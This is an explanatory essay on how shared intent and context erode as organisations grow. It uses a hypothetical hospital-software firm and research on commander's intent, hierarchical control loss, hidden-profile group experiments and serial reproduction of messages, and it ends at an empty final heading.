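# Why shared intent and context weaken as organisations grow

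## Shared intent, shared context and what size changes

An organisation is a group of people who divide up a job and then combine their work. In a small group this is often easy. People know what they are trying to achieve and why, they can see what the others are doing, and they talk when something unexpected comes up. In a large one, departments may work against each other, instructions may arrive without reasons, and two teams may find that they have spent a year building the same thing. Economists, philosophers, sociologists and soldiers have explained these problems in different ways, so it helps to define some terms before evaluating their explanations.

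Members of an organisation have shared intent when they understand what they are to achieve, and why, similarly enough to make compatible choices in a case no one foresaw. Shared context is the knowledge of facts, history, constraints and one another's work that they have in common and need in order to apply that intent. Organisational misalignment is a gap between what members do and what the organisation's stated intent calls for, whether it comes from ignorance, different interpretations or different interests.

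### Eight people in one room

An imaginary firm sells scheduling software to hospitals and has eight people, including its founder. The founder puts reliability before new features because a ward manager cannot tell who is coming in if the software goes down at a change of shift, and everyone at the firm has heard this reason. One morning the firm's largest customer asks for a shift-swapping feature by the end of the month. To meet that deadline, the engineers would have to change the database behind every hospital's rota with very little testing, which could cause an outage.

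The eight settle it before lunch. The salesman explains that the customer's contract is up for renewal. He learns about the database from an engineer. The woman who answers the support line remembers that the customer needs swaps on only two wards, which nobody else knew. The founder would rather lose the contract than take down the system for every other hospital. Someone proposes a trial on those two wards, using a separate copy of the system, and the salesman rings the customer.

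The founder's rule contributed fairly little here, since it excluded only one option. The solution combined facts known to three different people, and the group kept to it because everyone saw everyone else hear the decision. If the salesman stood to earn a commission on the renewal, the other seven probably knew that too and could take it into account when judging his enthusiasm.

People who hear something together gain what philosophers call common knowledge. A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if each member knows it, and common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) opens with an example in which every student comes to class knowing that the instructor will be late, and each may think that she alone knows. When one of them says so aloud, the students learn nothing new about the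 instructor, but they all now know that the others know.

People who share a goal can still act against it when each person's best move depends on what she expects of someone else. Suppose the salesman and the engineers all know that reliability comes first, but neither side is sure that the other takes it seriously. The salesman expects the engineers to give way under pressure, so he promises the date. The engineers assume he has already promised it, so they start cutting tests, and an outage follows.

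It is doubtful whether people ever have common knowledge in the strict sense, which requires endless levels of knowing what others know. Philosophers and economists have developed weaker notions for cases where people seem to lack it. For the hospital firm, a few levels would probably be enough.

### Words, reasons and unforeseen cases

Anyone at the firm can recite "reliability before features", but the founder needs much more from them than that. An engineer who knows only the words may refuse a rushed patch for a security hole because every change is a risk, while one who knows the reason behind them might see that the hole threatens the wards too. Even then, she has to judge how likely an attack is, find out what else is going live that night, and make a decision that fits with her colleagues' decisions. If she holds the patch back while the support desk tells hospitals that it is already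 in place, the hospitals will be misinformed, even though she and the support desk each did what seemed sensible to them.

The US Army has worked on this problem more deliberately than most organisations. *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence*, Shattuck's 2000 article in the Army journal Military Review, explained that the Army's 1993 operations manual defined the commander's intent as a concise statement of an operation's purpose. It was to guide subordinates "even when the plan and concept no longer apply", and officers two levels down had to understand it. But in practice, one brigade commander who was proud of his clear statements of intent wrote a long one that mostly covered method (which unit would go where and do what). When a battalion commander later asked him to clarify the mission, he replied with some irritation that the battalion commander should take care of one particular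 thing, because otherwise another task force would not get through. Shattuck thought this reply, which included the reason, was arguably the clearer statement of intent.

Shattuck, an Army officer who taught at West Point, also measured how well company commanders followed their battalion commander's intent when the situation changed unexpectedly. He studied four active-duty battalion commanders, each with four company commanders. The battalion commanders received a brigade order to defend a sector and had a week to write their own orders, including a statement of intent. The company commanders took another week to write their orders and brief them back. Shattuck then introduced two situation reports. In one, a company could no longer carry out its assigned mission but could still serve the battalion commander's larger purpose. In the other, the company had completed its mission easily and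 had to decide what to do next. Each battalion commander described what he expected his company commanders to do and afterwards judged what they had chosen.

That gave 32 episodes. The battalion commanders found a match in 17 of them, or 53 per cent. But three of the 17 matched only by coincidence, because the company commander had misread the information he had. In three more, the battalion commander counted a decision as a match even though it differed substantially from his own. Excluding these six leaves 11 of 32, about a third.

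These scores are low for such favourable conditions, with one step of hierarchy, a written intent, a common doctrine and two weeks to prepare. Sixteen company commanders is a small sample, though, and a superior's expectation is a debatable yardstick, since a subordinate may sometimes have the better idea. Shattuck found no sign that officers who had served longer under their commander did better, but with so few officers, whose service ranged from one week to 21 months, he could easily have missed a modest effect. He also did not compare large units with small ones. The test does show that a group of five can fail to share an intent that one of them has written down for the other four, so an account of how growth affects shared intent cannot assume that small groups start in perfect agreement.

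The officers who succeeded used the intent and the context together. They first worked out where friendly and enemy forces were, went back to the statement of intent, and recognised that they would have to coordinate with neighbouring units before they moved. Those who failed generally did not refer to the statement at all.

### Ignorance, interpretation and preference

Suppose the hospital firm has grown, and a release manager launches the rushed feature on a Friday night, causing eleven hospitals to lose their rotas. She may have ignored the founder's rule, as it appears from outside, but other explanations are possible.

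She may not have known the rule, perhaps because she joined last month and no one told her. Or she may have known the rule but not that the feature touched the shared database. The second case would be a gap in context, and repeating the rule to her would not help.

She may have interpreted the rule differently. To someone who has spent ten years among customers, a reliable supplier delivers on the promised day, and by that definition she did put reliability first. Similarly, some of Shattuck's battalion and company commanders disagreed about the meaning of doctrinal terms. An officer who defines "delay" differently from his commander may make the wrong decision in good faith. The problem also occurs outside armies. *Policy implementation and cognition* (Spillane, Reiser and Reimer, 2002) presents a framework for studying why local implementation of education policy is so difficult, which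 centres on how implementers make sense of what policymakers ask of them.

Or she may have understood the founder but preferred something else. Her bonus may depend on the renewal, or she may think the founder is wrong and the firm will fail without new features.

One way to tell these apart is to give her all the facts and ask what the founder would have wanted. If she did not know them, she will say she should have waited. If she read the rule differently, she will defend the release as exactly what the founder asked for. If she preferred the bonus, she can say correctly what the founder wanted, although she may have reasons not to. The diagnosis matters because each problem needs a different remedy. Another message to all staff will not change the behaviour of someone who is paid to do the opposite, and nobody will learn about the database from a new bonus scheme.

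Real cases are less clear-cut, because a person may drift towards the reading of a rule that benefits her without noticing that she has chosen it. A misaligned employee is also not necessarily mistaken. The founder's priorities may be bad, and an employee who departs from them may help the hospitals.

### From eight people to 4,681

If the firm grows to 4,096 front-line staff and every manager has a span of control of eight (eight direct reports), the front line needs 512 team leaders, who report to 64 managers, who report to eight directors, who report to the founder. The firm then has five layers and 4,681 people.

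People usually dramatise such growth by counting pairs. A group of n people has n(n-1)/2 possible pairs, so the original eight had 28 and the large firm has 10,953,540. Headcount has grown by a factof about 585, and the number of pairs by a factor of about 391,000. As the firm adds layers, the table compares the number of possible pairs with the much smaller number of pairs who share a team. A team is a manager and the eight people who report to that manager.

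| Layers | Front-line staff | Everyone | Possible pairs | Pairs within a team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 9 | 36 | 36 |
| 3 | 64 | 73 | 2,628 | 324 |
| 4 | 512 | 585 | 170,820 | 2,628 |
| 5 | 4,096 | 4,681 | 10,953,540 | 21,060 |

The figure of eleven million is misleading because it counts every conversation that could take place, and nobody has shown that the work requires them all. If people needed to talk only to their own team, 21,060 pairs would be enough, about one in 520 of the possible pairs. A front-line employee would have to keep up with eight colleagues (seven peers and a team leader), compared with seven for each of the original eight people, so growth would hardly change anybody's working day.

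The number of links the work needs depends on interdependence, the degree to which the right action for one person or unit depends on what another does. In *The Role of Interdependence in the Micro-Foundations of Organization Design*, Raveendran, Silvestri and Gulati (2020) reviewed the research and adopted a strict test, under which two tasks are interdependent if the value of doing each depends on whether someone does the other. They also revisited the sociologist James Thompson's 1967 classification. Two trainers who teach nurses at different hospitals have pooled interdependence. Each works alone and the firm adds up the results, so common rules are enough to coordinate them. A developer who passes code to a tester has sequential interdependence with her. Two engineers who each keep having to adjust to the other's changes have reciprocal interdependence, so they have to talk to each other.

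Managers can use this to keep down the number of links needed, by putting people whose work is reciprocally interdependent into one team so that only the weaker links cross team boundaries. Puranam, Raveendran and Knudsen (2012) argued in *Organization design* that two people can be interdependent without needing to process information between them. For instance, two developers who write to the same published data format can produce programs that fit together without ever having met.

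All this works as long as managers know which pieces of work depend on each other. Raveendran and colleagues point out that they often don't, because work has become less predictable and people discover some dependencies only while doing it. In the rushed feature example, the salesman, the database engineer and the woman on the support line don't normally need one another, so a sensible designer would put them in separate departments. But when the customer rings, the three need to talk together. In a firm of eight, they already share a room. In the large firm, all three may be on the front line, where about seven in eight pairs of staff have no common superior except the founder.

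A clear goal does not make up for a missing link of this kind. According to the Military Review article, in Israel's 1956 Sinai campaign General Moshe Dayan gave his unit commanders a target, an axis of advance and 48 hours to reach the Suez Canal, and told them not to signal for more men or vehicles. The aim was clear, but the brigade commanders failed to coordinate their movements, and once an entire brigade watched while two others fought for an objective. Dayan later concluded that he had given his commanders too much independence.

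Addressing everyone at once doesn't solve the problem either. The founder can speak to 4,681 people by video as easily as to eight, and afterwards the sentence "reliability before features" is very close to common knowledge. Its meaning may not be, because an announcement produces common knowledge only if listeners interpret it in the same way and can count on one another to do so. In the small room, she could check how people understood her because they answered back. Spending half an hour with each of the other 4,680 would take her 2,340 hours, more than a working year.

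### Headcount and what comes with it

As the firm described so far grew, it added layers and departments as well as people. Firms that grow this large also tend to acquire several offices and a steady stream of newcomers. These changes usually happen together, but they can happen separately.

The number of layers depends on the span of control as much as on headcount. With a span of 64, the same 4,096 front-line staff need 64 managers and a founder, so the firm has three layers instead of five. Instructions pass through fewer steps, which leaves fewer chances for something to be lost, but a manager with 64 subordinates has less time for each. Specialisation is a separate choice from both span and headcount. If all 4,096 did the same job, each for a different hospital, the firm would be just as large, but most of its interdependence would be pooled.

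A firm of any size can be dispersed or share one site. Eight people can work from eight cities, and several thousand can share a campus. Turnover, the rate at which people leave and are replaced, can also be high in a small firm. A firm of eight that replaces six people in a year has lost most of those who remember why the founder cares about reliability. The speed of growth also matters, whatever size a firm reaches. If the hospital firm takes 20 years to reach 4,681 people, most newcomers can learn from colleagues who have been there for some time, but if it takes three, many will learn from people who arrived the month before.

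A simple comparison of large and small organisations therefore cannot show what effect size has. If a survey finds that staff in large firms understand their leaders' priorities less well, the cause might be headcount, the extra layers of management or a recent doubling of the workforce at the large firms in the sample. The founder would want to know which, because she can hardly run 4,000 hospital accounts with eight people, but she can give a manager more direct reports, move two teams into one building or hire more slowly.

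## Why no one can know the whole of a large organisation

A person at the hospital firm works about 40 hours a week, whether the firm has eight people or 4,681. At the larger size, there are more customers, more code and a longer history to learn about in the same hours. Beyond some size, each member can learn only part of what the others know, and has to choose that part without having seen the rest.

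James March and Herbert Simon based much of their 1958 book *Organizations* on this limit, which Simon called bounded rationality. People try to choose sensibly, but they attend to only a few things at a time, know only some of their options and cannot work out every consequence. They therefore act on a simplified picture of their situation and tend to accept the first option that is good enough. Organisations make decisions easier by dividing a large problem into parts that one person can think about. An engineer who looks after the rota database need not think about contracts and hiring, so she will know little about either.

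In *The Limits of Organization* (1974), the economist Kenneth Arrow treated people's capacity to absorb information as a fixed input to production. A firm can keep adding files, telephones and analysts, but the returns diminish because information affects a decision only after somebody has absorbed it, and each person can absorb only so much. Arrow also regarded learning to use a source of information as an investment that people cannot recover. An engineer who has spent a year learning to read the database's error logs will probably keep reading them, even in a week when the support desk has more important news.

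### Eighty conversations a week

Suppose that keeping up with one colleague takes half an hour of conversation a week. A 40-hour week has room for 80 such conversations, so everyone in a firm of 81 people could keep up with everyone else, but only if they did no other work. If people can spare only ten hours a week, the limit is 21 people. The table applies the same half-hour to a front-line employee as the firm grows, assuming each manager has eight reports.

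| People in the firm | Weekly hours to keep up with everyone | Weekly hours to keep up with her team | Share of colleagues in her team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 73 | 36 | 4 | 11% |
| 585 | 292 | 4 | 1.4% |
| 4,681 | 2,340 | 4 | 0.2% |

Talking to people one at a time is a slow way to pass on news. If everyone met in one hall and each person spoke for five minutes, the meeting would fill a 40-hour week once the firm had 480 people. If each pair instead talked once a quarter rather than once a week, the limit would rise from 81 people to 1,041, but an employee's news of a colleague would be more than six weeks old on average. A small firm may never reach these limits, but the time each person needs still rises in proportion to headcount, and a firm of 4,681 people is too large for either arrangement.

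Teams keep each front-line worker's load at four hours however large the firm becomes, while a team leader with eight reports, seven fellow leaders and a manager needs eight hours. Teams save this time only because people in different teams no longer talk to each other, so each team knows almost nothing about most of the others. Much of this ignorance is harmless where interdependence is pooled, as it is between the nurse trainers. But the sales team also doesn't learn the support desk's fact about the two wards, and can't tell that it is missing it.

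### What specialists gain and lose

People put up with this ignorance because specialising makes them better at their own work. Becker and Murphy (1994, first published 1992) modelled this trade-off in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*. In their model, making a product requires a full range of tasks, and the least productive task limits output. A team of n identical workers divides the tasks equally, so in a larger team each worker has fewer tasks and more time to become good at each. Output per worker, B, therefore rises with n. In their main example B is proportional to H^γ × n^θ, where H is general knowledge, γ measures how much that knowledge helps people acquire skills, and θ measures how much the time they spend acquiring skills raises their productivity.

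Fitting the specialists' work together has a cost, C, which also rises with n. Net output per worker is therefore

y = B(H, n) − C(n).

The team should grow as long as another member adds more to B than to C, and stop growing when the two increases are equal. As an invented example, let B be 10√n and C be n − 1, where n is the size of the team. C is then zero for a person working alone, who has no one to coordinate with.

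| Team size | Output per person | Coordination cost per person | Net output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 9 | 30 | 8 | 22 |
| 25 | 50 | 24 | 26 |
| 49 | 70 | 48 | 22 |
| 100 | 100 | 99 | 1 |

Net output peaks at 25 people, but a manager who looked only at output before coordination costs would keep hiring. If growth in general knowledge raises B to 12√n, the best size becomes 36, and each person covers a narrower range of tasks. Becker and Murphy therefore thought that people gain modern expertise partly by accepting "ignorance about what other people do".

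Most paediatricians in a city, for example, do not specialise in a particular disease, because parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several specialists to find out. But treating liver disease and cancer requires so much knowledge that specialists are worth the extra coordination.

The founder cannot use the model to work out how large her firm should be. Becker and Murphy's "team" includes everyone who contributes to a product, even if they work for different firms. Their coordination cost includes failures of communication, but also shirking and "hold-up", in which members try to extract a larger share of the proceeds from the others. A team might therefore stop growing at 25 because its members shirk, even though they still have attention to spare. Becker and Murphy also assume that the cost rises with team size, and rely on other theoretical work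 to support this. Measurements were scarce at the time. In *Limits of Firm Size*, Canbäck (1997) surveyed the literature and concluded that size has significant disadvantages, but that nobody had quantified them coherently.

### Planners who overlook the cost

Becker and Murphy assume that real teams are efficient, which they consider a good approximation in competitive markets. But managers have to notice the coordination cost to take it into account when they choose a team's size, and there is some evidence that people underestimate it.

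The best-known warning is Brooks's law, that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, proposed it in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Newcomers have to learn about the project from the people trying to finish it, someone has to divide the work again, and more people have to keep one another informed. Brooks based the law on experience, not a controlled comparison, and called it an outrageous oversimplification. It also concerns only people added to a project that is already late, so it does not show that projects should start with small teams.

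Heath and Staudenmayer (2000), in *Coordination neglect*, offered a psychological explanation for such mistakes. They argued that people who organise a job concentrate on dividing it up and think too little about putting the pieces back together. People also tend to focus on single components, for instance by investing in highly specialised ones, even when the components depend closely on one another. They then communicate too little, because someone who knows a thing finds it hard to take the perspective of someone who doesn't (the "curse of knowledge"), and specialists find it harder still to explain themselves to specialists in other fields. The economist Nicolai Foss recommended the paper as a corrective to his own discipline. In *Coordination Problems in the Theory of the Firm* (2010), he complained that many textbooks name coordination and motivation as the two basic problems of organisation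 but give 95 per cent of the space to motivation, although highly motivated people often fail to coordinate.

In *The team scaling fallacy*, Staats, Milkman and Fox (2012) tested part of this explanation with LEGO. In their first experiment, 267 executive MBA students worked in random teams of two or four to build a 50-piece figure from memory. During planning, only one member of a team could look at the model at a time. The researchers measured labour in person-minutes, so ten minutes' work by a team of four counted as 40. Pairs needed 36 person-minutes on average and teams of four needed 53. Students at another university, who earned a bonus for accurate guesses, guessed 23 and 30. They expected the larger teams to use more labour, but guessed less than half the actual difference.

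A second experiment, with 80 MBA students and a 188-piece set, produced a larger error. Teams of four used 54 per cent more labour than pairs (112 person-minutes against 72). The 197 outside estimators expected hardly any difference, guessing 47 and 50 person-minutes. Asked for their reasoning, 54 per cent of them mentioned gains from a larger team and 38 per cent mentioned losses. The builders, who guessed beforehand, also underestimated the difference.

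The teams of four finished sooner, though, in about 28 minutes against 36, and a manager with a deadline might pay for 54 per cent more labour to save that time. It is also unclear how much of the extra labour came from poor communication, since four people around one small LEGO set can get in one another's way even if each knows what the others are doing. The experiments are better evidence that people underestimate the extra labour a larger team needs than of why it needs more.

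Staats and colleagues then looked at 1,118 projects at a software company, with teams of between two and 151 people. Larger teams tended to use more labour relative to the estimate, with about 18 extra people associated with an increase of 3.5 percentage points. The effect is modest, and the company estimated well (its median project used 3.9 per cent less labour than planned). Trouble may also explain the team size, if managers added people to projects that were already struggling. This is less likely because the pattern held when the researchers counted only the people working on a project at its midpoint, but a project can be in trouble by then too.

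This does not mean that small teams are generally better. Watts, Mao and Suri noted in *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task* that neither theory nor evidence consistently favours smaller or larger teams for complex tasks.

### Groups that discuss what everyone already knows

When the hospital firm had eight people, it found a good solution partly because the woman on the support line mentioned the two wards. Psychologists have studied how often people in her position speak up and how often it helps. They usually use a hidden profile, a problem in which the facts everyone knows favour the wrong answer, so a group can find the right one only by pooling what its members know individually. Garold Stasser and William Titus published the classic experiment in 1985.

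*Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives an example with three judges and two candidates. Candidate A has six merits and three faults, and candidate B has three merits and six faults. Each judge knows all of A's faults and B's merits, but only two of A's merits and two of B's faults. Each therefore sees more faults than merits in A and the reverse in B, and all three prefer B, the worse candidate.

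Members of a group could pool their knowledge by telling one another everything, but Stasser and Titus's information-sampling model shows why crucial facts may not come up. If each member has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any given fact she knows, a fact known to only one person has a 30 per cent chance of coming up, whatever the size of the group. A fact known to all n members comes up unless they all leave it out, so its chance is 1 − 0.7^n, which is 66 per cent in a group of three and 94 per cent in a group of eight. Adding people who know only the common facts makes those facts more likely to come up, but not the others. The model is crude, since it assumes that people decide what to mention independently of one another.

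Later experiments have mostly confirmed the problem. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports the results of a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had all the information. Larger groups usually talked for longer and spent a greater share of the discussion on facts that everyone already knew. Jarrett (2009) described another meta-analysis, by Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, of 72 studies and 4,795 groups. Those groups spent most of their time on information that all members already had, and groups that discussed more of what only some members knew tended to make better decisions.

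In the original experiment, as many as 33 per cent of subjects preferred a different candidate from the one the design assumed, so these groups may have failed because their members wanted different things. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes addressed this by giving every characteristic a rating and paying subjects for choosing the best candidate. The groups still found that candidate less often than they would have by guessing. This is good evidence that people can share a goal, agree on how to judge success and sit in the same room, and still go wrong because one of them has context the others lack.

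The failure rates do not carry over directly to firms. Experimenters design hidden profiles so that the common facts mislead, whereas in ordinary work those facts may usually point the right way. *Quality of group decisions by board members* points out that most of the subjects have been undergraduates, but adds that discussion procedures meant to solve the problem are often ineffective. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* suggests that groups may overlook less if they believe their task has a demonstrably correct answer. In one respect, however, the experiments make the task easier than it is in a large firm, because the person with the missing fact is always at the meeting.

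### Documents, search and chat

If a firm writes everything down, people can answer many questions without knowing the whole organisation, because they can look up the part that matters. An engineer who wonders whether a new feature touches the shared database can find the answer in a minute, and it makes little difference whether the firm has eight people or 4,681.

But she has to wonder about it first. The salesman who promises the shift-swapping feature has no reason to search the support records for the number of wards, because he doesn't suspect the number matters. Even if he came across it, he would need to know about the risk to the database to see that a trial on two wards could solve the problem.

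No one can read everything just in case it matters. If each of the 4,681 people wrote one page a week and a page took two minutes to read, keeping up would take 156 hours a week. Chat reaches people who did not know to ask, but every message sent to a thousand people takes a little of each person's attention.

Begel and Layman (2009) conducted 31 interviews with 26 members of a 300-person software team at Microsoft. They identified communication as one of the three main influences on coordination, along with capacity and cooperation, even though Microsoft presumably had plenty of e-mail and shared documents. The interviews cannot show how much worse the team would have done without those tools.

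Easier communication may also lead people to divide their work more finely. In the invented example above, halving the coordination cost per colleague raises the best team size from 25 to 100. Net output per person almost doubles, from 26 to 50.5, but each person now handles a hundredth of the tasks instead of a twenty-fifth. Each person's total coordination cost also rises, from 24 to 49.5, because they have so many more colleagues. Other figures would give different results, but the example shows that better communication tools can leave each person knowing a smaller part of the whole.

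## What is lost as instructions and reports pass through layers

In the firm of eight, the founder told everyone herself why reliability comes first. In the five-layer firm, she tells eight directors, who tell their managers, who tell the team leaders, who tell the front line. What the support desk knows about the two wards has to go up through the same four steps. Any message between the founder and a front-line employee goes through three people, each of whom passes on her own version of what she heard.

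Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, argued that the losses along such chains ultimately limit the size of a firm. His model shows how modest losses at each step could do this. He drew on the economist Kenneth Boulding, who thought that the leaders of large and authoritarian organisations were likely to be "operating in purely imaginary worlds".

### From one step to four

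Williamson assumed that a subordinate carries out a fraction *a* of what her superior intends, where *a* is between 0 and 1. The rest is control loss, which comes partly from the reports the superior bases her instructions on and partly from the instructions themselves. Williamson expected some control loss even among people who want exactly the same thing.

A firm with n layers has n − 1 steps from top to bottom. If each step preserves a fraction a of the founder's intention, a^(n−1) of it reaches the front line. A five-layer firm keeps about 66 per cent if each step preserves 90 per cent (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and about 41 per cent if each preserves 80 per cent. For 90 per cent to survive all four steps, each step would have to preserve 97.4 per cent.

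A larger firm may still earn more. If every manager has a span of control of s, the front line has s^(n−1) people. Williamson assumed that each of them produces in proportion to the share of the intention that reaches her, so total output is (as)^(n−1). With a span of eight and *a* at 0.9, another layer multiplies output by 7.2. But it also adds wages. Front-line staff earn w, and people in each higher layer earn b times as much as those just below them. If P is the price of a unit of output minus the cost of materials, the firm's profit is

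P(as)^(n−1) − w[s^(n−1) + b·s^(n−2) + … + b^(n−1)].

As an invented example, suppose w is 1, P is 2, b is 1.5, the span is eight and fidelity is 90 per cent per step.

| Layers | Front-line staff | Share of intention that arrives | Revenue | Wages | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 90% | 14.4 | 9.5 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 64 | 81% | 103.7 | 78.3 | 25.4 |
| 4 | 512 | 73% | 746.5 | 629.4 | 117.1 |
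| 5 | 4,096 | 66% | 5,374.8 | 5,040.1 | 334.7 |
| 6 | 32,768 | 59% | 38,698.4 | 40,328.1 | −1,629.7 |

The firm does best with five layers. In a tall firm, each front-line employee costs about 1.23, including her share of the managers' pay. She brings in 1.31 with five layers but only 1.18 with six. If nothing were lost between layers, she would always bring in 2, and the firm could grow without limit. According to Goubko and Mishin's *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms*, the economist Martin Beckmann reached a similar conclusion in 1960. He counted only managers' wages as the cost of a hierarchy and found that these wages rise roughly in line with the firm's size, so they cannot limit it.

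Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, gives Williamson's general solution for the best number of layers:

n* = 1 + [ln(w/P) + ln(s/(s − b)) + ln(ln s / ln(as))] / ln a.

For the invented firm this comes to 5.1. But the answer is extremely sensitive to *a*. If fidelity per step falls to 80 per cent, the best firm has three layers and 64 front-line staff. If it rises to 95 per cent, the best firm has ten layers and 134 million front-line staff, far more than any employer has. Williamson took *a* as given, so his model explains why a firm's size might have a limit but is little help in working out where that limit lies.

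### Losses that multiply

Williamson assumed that losses multiply, that they are equal at every step and that nobody corrects them, but each assumption could be wrong.

Multiplying means that each person loses a tenth of what reached her, not a tenth of the original. Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued in 1980 that errors instead grow in a straight line with the length of the chain, and that effective monitoring can reduce them, so organisations can grow without losing efficiency. van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, rejected this because a copy cannot be more faithful than its original. But managers can also question a message and check it with someone else. A team leader who hears that the firm will "release reliably every Friday" may find this odd, ring a director and learn that the founder wanted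 no Friday releases.

Assuming an equal loss at each step is also a simplification. A director who has worked with the founder for ten years probably understands her better than a new team leader understands his manager. The span of control also matters. The flatter firm, with a span of 64, would keep 81 per cent overall at the same fidelity per step, but if its managers were so busy that fidelity fell below 81 per cent at each step, it would keep less than the tall firm.

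Williamson allowed for this in an extended version, in which *a* falls as the span *s* widens, according to the formula exp(−ks²), where k sets how quickly. He concluded that larger firms have more layers and narrower spans. Mookherjee suspects that this result depends on the formula, which does penalise wide spans heavily. If it gives 90 per cent at a span of eight, it gives about 0.1 per cent at 64. *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* starts from the time that layers take, not from lost accuracy, and concludes that spans should generally widen towards the bottom.

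It is also unclear what 66 per cent of an intention would mean. An engineer who knows the founder's instruction but not the reason for it will do well on ordinary days and badly on the day of the security patch. Shattuck's battalion commanders saw their intent matched in 53 per cent of episodes after a single step, but nobody had planned for those situations. Compounding that figure over four steps of ordinary work would leave 8 per cent, and it is hard to believe any five-layer organisation could run on that.

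### What a chain does to a message

Williamson cited the psychologist Frederic Bartlett's experiments on serial reproduction as evidence that messages change on the way. One person reads a passage and reproduces it from memory, the next does the same with that version, and so on. In *Remembering* (1932) and earlier work, Bartlett found that names and numbers rarely lasted more than a few retellings and that opinions and conclusions could turn into their opposites. In a chain of drawings, an owl had become a recognisable cat after eighteen people had redrawn it.

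Bartlett also observed that people could be well satisfied with their own versions, believing they had left out only unimportant details. In a firm, this satisfaction may do more harm than the forgetting itself, because a director who has forgotten the founder's reason but thinks she has passed on everything important has no cause to ask for it again.

Passing information through a chain of people distorts it more than having one person recall it repeatedly. In *Bartlett revisited*, Roediger, Meade and colleagues (2014) compared the two using lists of related words that often lead people to recall a word that wasn't there. For example, after reading "bed", "rest" and "dream", many remember "sleep". People who recalled a list several times kept about as many of its words each time. When the words passed from person to person, distortion was greater relative to what people recalled correctly.

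The changes also tend to reflect the people who pass the message on. Bartlett's participants gave the material features of their own culture, according to *Bartlett (1932), stories*, a page in the documentation for Dallinger, a software package for running experiments. *How memory biases affect information transmission* analyses chains of retelling mathematically, examining how they reshape a message to reflect the biases of the people who remember it.

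Suppose the founder wants ten days of testing before each release, while everyone below her expects the usual two. Each person passes on a figure that is 80 per cent what they heard and 20 per cent what they expected. The directors then pass on 8.4 days, the managers 7.1 and the team leaders 6.1, and the front line remembers about 5.3. In a long enough chain, the figure would get close to two days whatever the founder had said. But if everyone had expected ten days, they would have passed the figure on unchanged, even with equally poor memories. Instructions therefore change more when they surprise the people relaying them, and the founder most needs them relayed accurately when she is asking for something new.

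People can still remember accurately. Ost and Costall argue in *Misremembering Bartlett* that later psychologists have wrongly credited Bartlett with the view that remembering can never be accurate. Firms also don't have to rely on memory, because an e-mail can preserve the founder's exact words and numbers however many times it is forwarded. But her directors still have to turn those words into plans, and her managers have to turn the plans into tasks, and each of them has to decide what the words mean for their own people.

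### Claims without their caveats

Bartlett's participants had no particular reason to be accurate, but *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information* (Graeber, Noy and Roth, 2025) reports online experiments in which people could earn money for accuracy. Some of the more than 5,000 participants listened to a recording with two forecasts, one about house prices in an American city and one about the revenue of an American retailer, then recorded their own versions for others. One in ten was eligible for a $20 bonus, and their chance of winning it was higher the closer their version's effect on listeners' beliefs was to the original's. The researchers varied whether each forecast predicted a rise or a fall, and whether the speaker sounded reliable or unreliable.

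People who heard the original forecasts had little trouble identifying either the prediction or the speaker's reliability. Changing the forecast from a fall to a rise moved their beliefs about what the speaker had predicted by 1.37 standard deviations, and changing the speaker from unreliable to reliable moved their beliefs about reliability by 1.18. Among people who heard a retelling, these effects shrank to 0.88 and 0.12. A single retelling had removed about a third of the information about the prediction and about nine-tenths of the information about the speaker's reliability.

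Nearly all of the retellings included the prediction, but only about a third mentioned its reliability. Even the longest retellings, which were about as long as the originals, usually left reliability out, so length does not explain the omission. The speakers could say how reliable the original was when the researchers asked, and they rated reliability as equally important to pass on, but it did not come to mind while they were talking. When the recording screen reminded them to mention both, the gap between the loss of the prediction and the loss of its reliability disappeared.

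As forecasts were retold, reliable ones came to seem less reliable and unreliable ones more reliable. Suppose one engineer at the hospital firm reports that the database will certainly fail under the new feature, and another reports a vague feeling that the login page might. After a retelling or two, the risks may sound about equally serious to the founder, and she would then worry too little about the database and too much about the login page.

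Graeber and colleagues cite a 2014 study by the research organisation RAND of the American intelligence services' 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. The estimate's executive summary left out several qualifiers that appeared in the full text, and as the draft went up the chain of command, people treated its conclusions "increasingly definitively". The experiments cannot show how often this happens in organisations, because they tested one spoken handoff between strangers who could not ask each other questions. A director can ask how sure an engineer is, but may not think to. When the researchers examined a large collection of everyday British conversations, they found that people who wanted information almost never asked how reliable it was.

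### Eight pages for the founder

Even people with perfect memories would have to leave things out when reporting upwards. Suppose each of the 4,096 front-line employees writes one page a week, and each team leader, manager and director condenses eight pages into one. The founder gets eight pages, each of which stands for 512 originals. The support desk's note about the two wards might take up a few lines of one original page. It will reach the founder only if a team leader, a manager and a director all keep it, and none of them knows that the founder is about to discuss that customer.

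Williamson saw a trade-off that every expanding firm faces. A chief executive who is already fully occupied cannot take in news from a new division without giving up some detail about the old ones. Her instructions also become less detailed because she has more people to instruct. Detail is lost even when nobody hides anything, although a manager may also have reasons to leave bad news out.

When reports are condensed, information that fits the reporting form is also more likely to survive. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn describe a United Nations soil survey that one of them came across in Sierra Leone in the 1980s. The UN was to supply foreign experts and the local government was to supply transport, which never arrived. The experts ran out of desk work after a few months but were still there two or three years later. The UN controlled its spending strictly, so the budget was probably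 in order, but nobody at the top knew that the project was producing nothing. This is one person's recollection, and somebody may well have chosen not to report the problem.

### Lost effort and lost meaning

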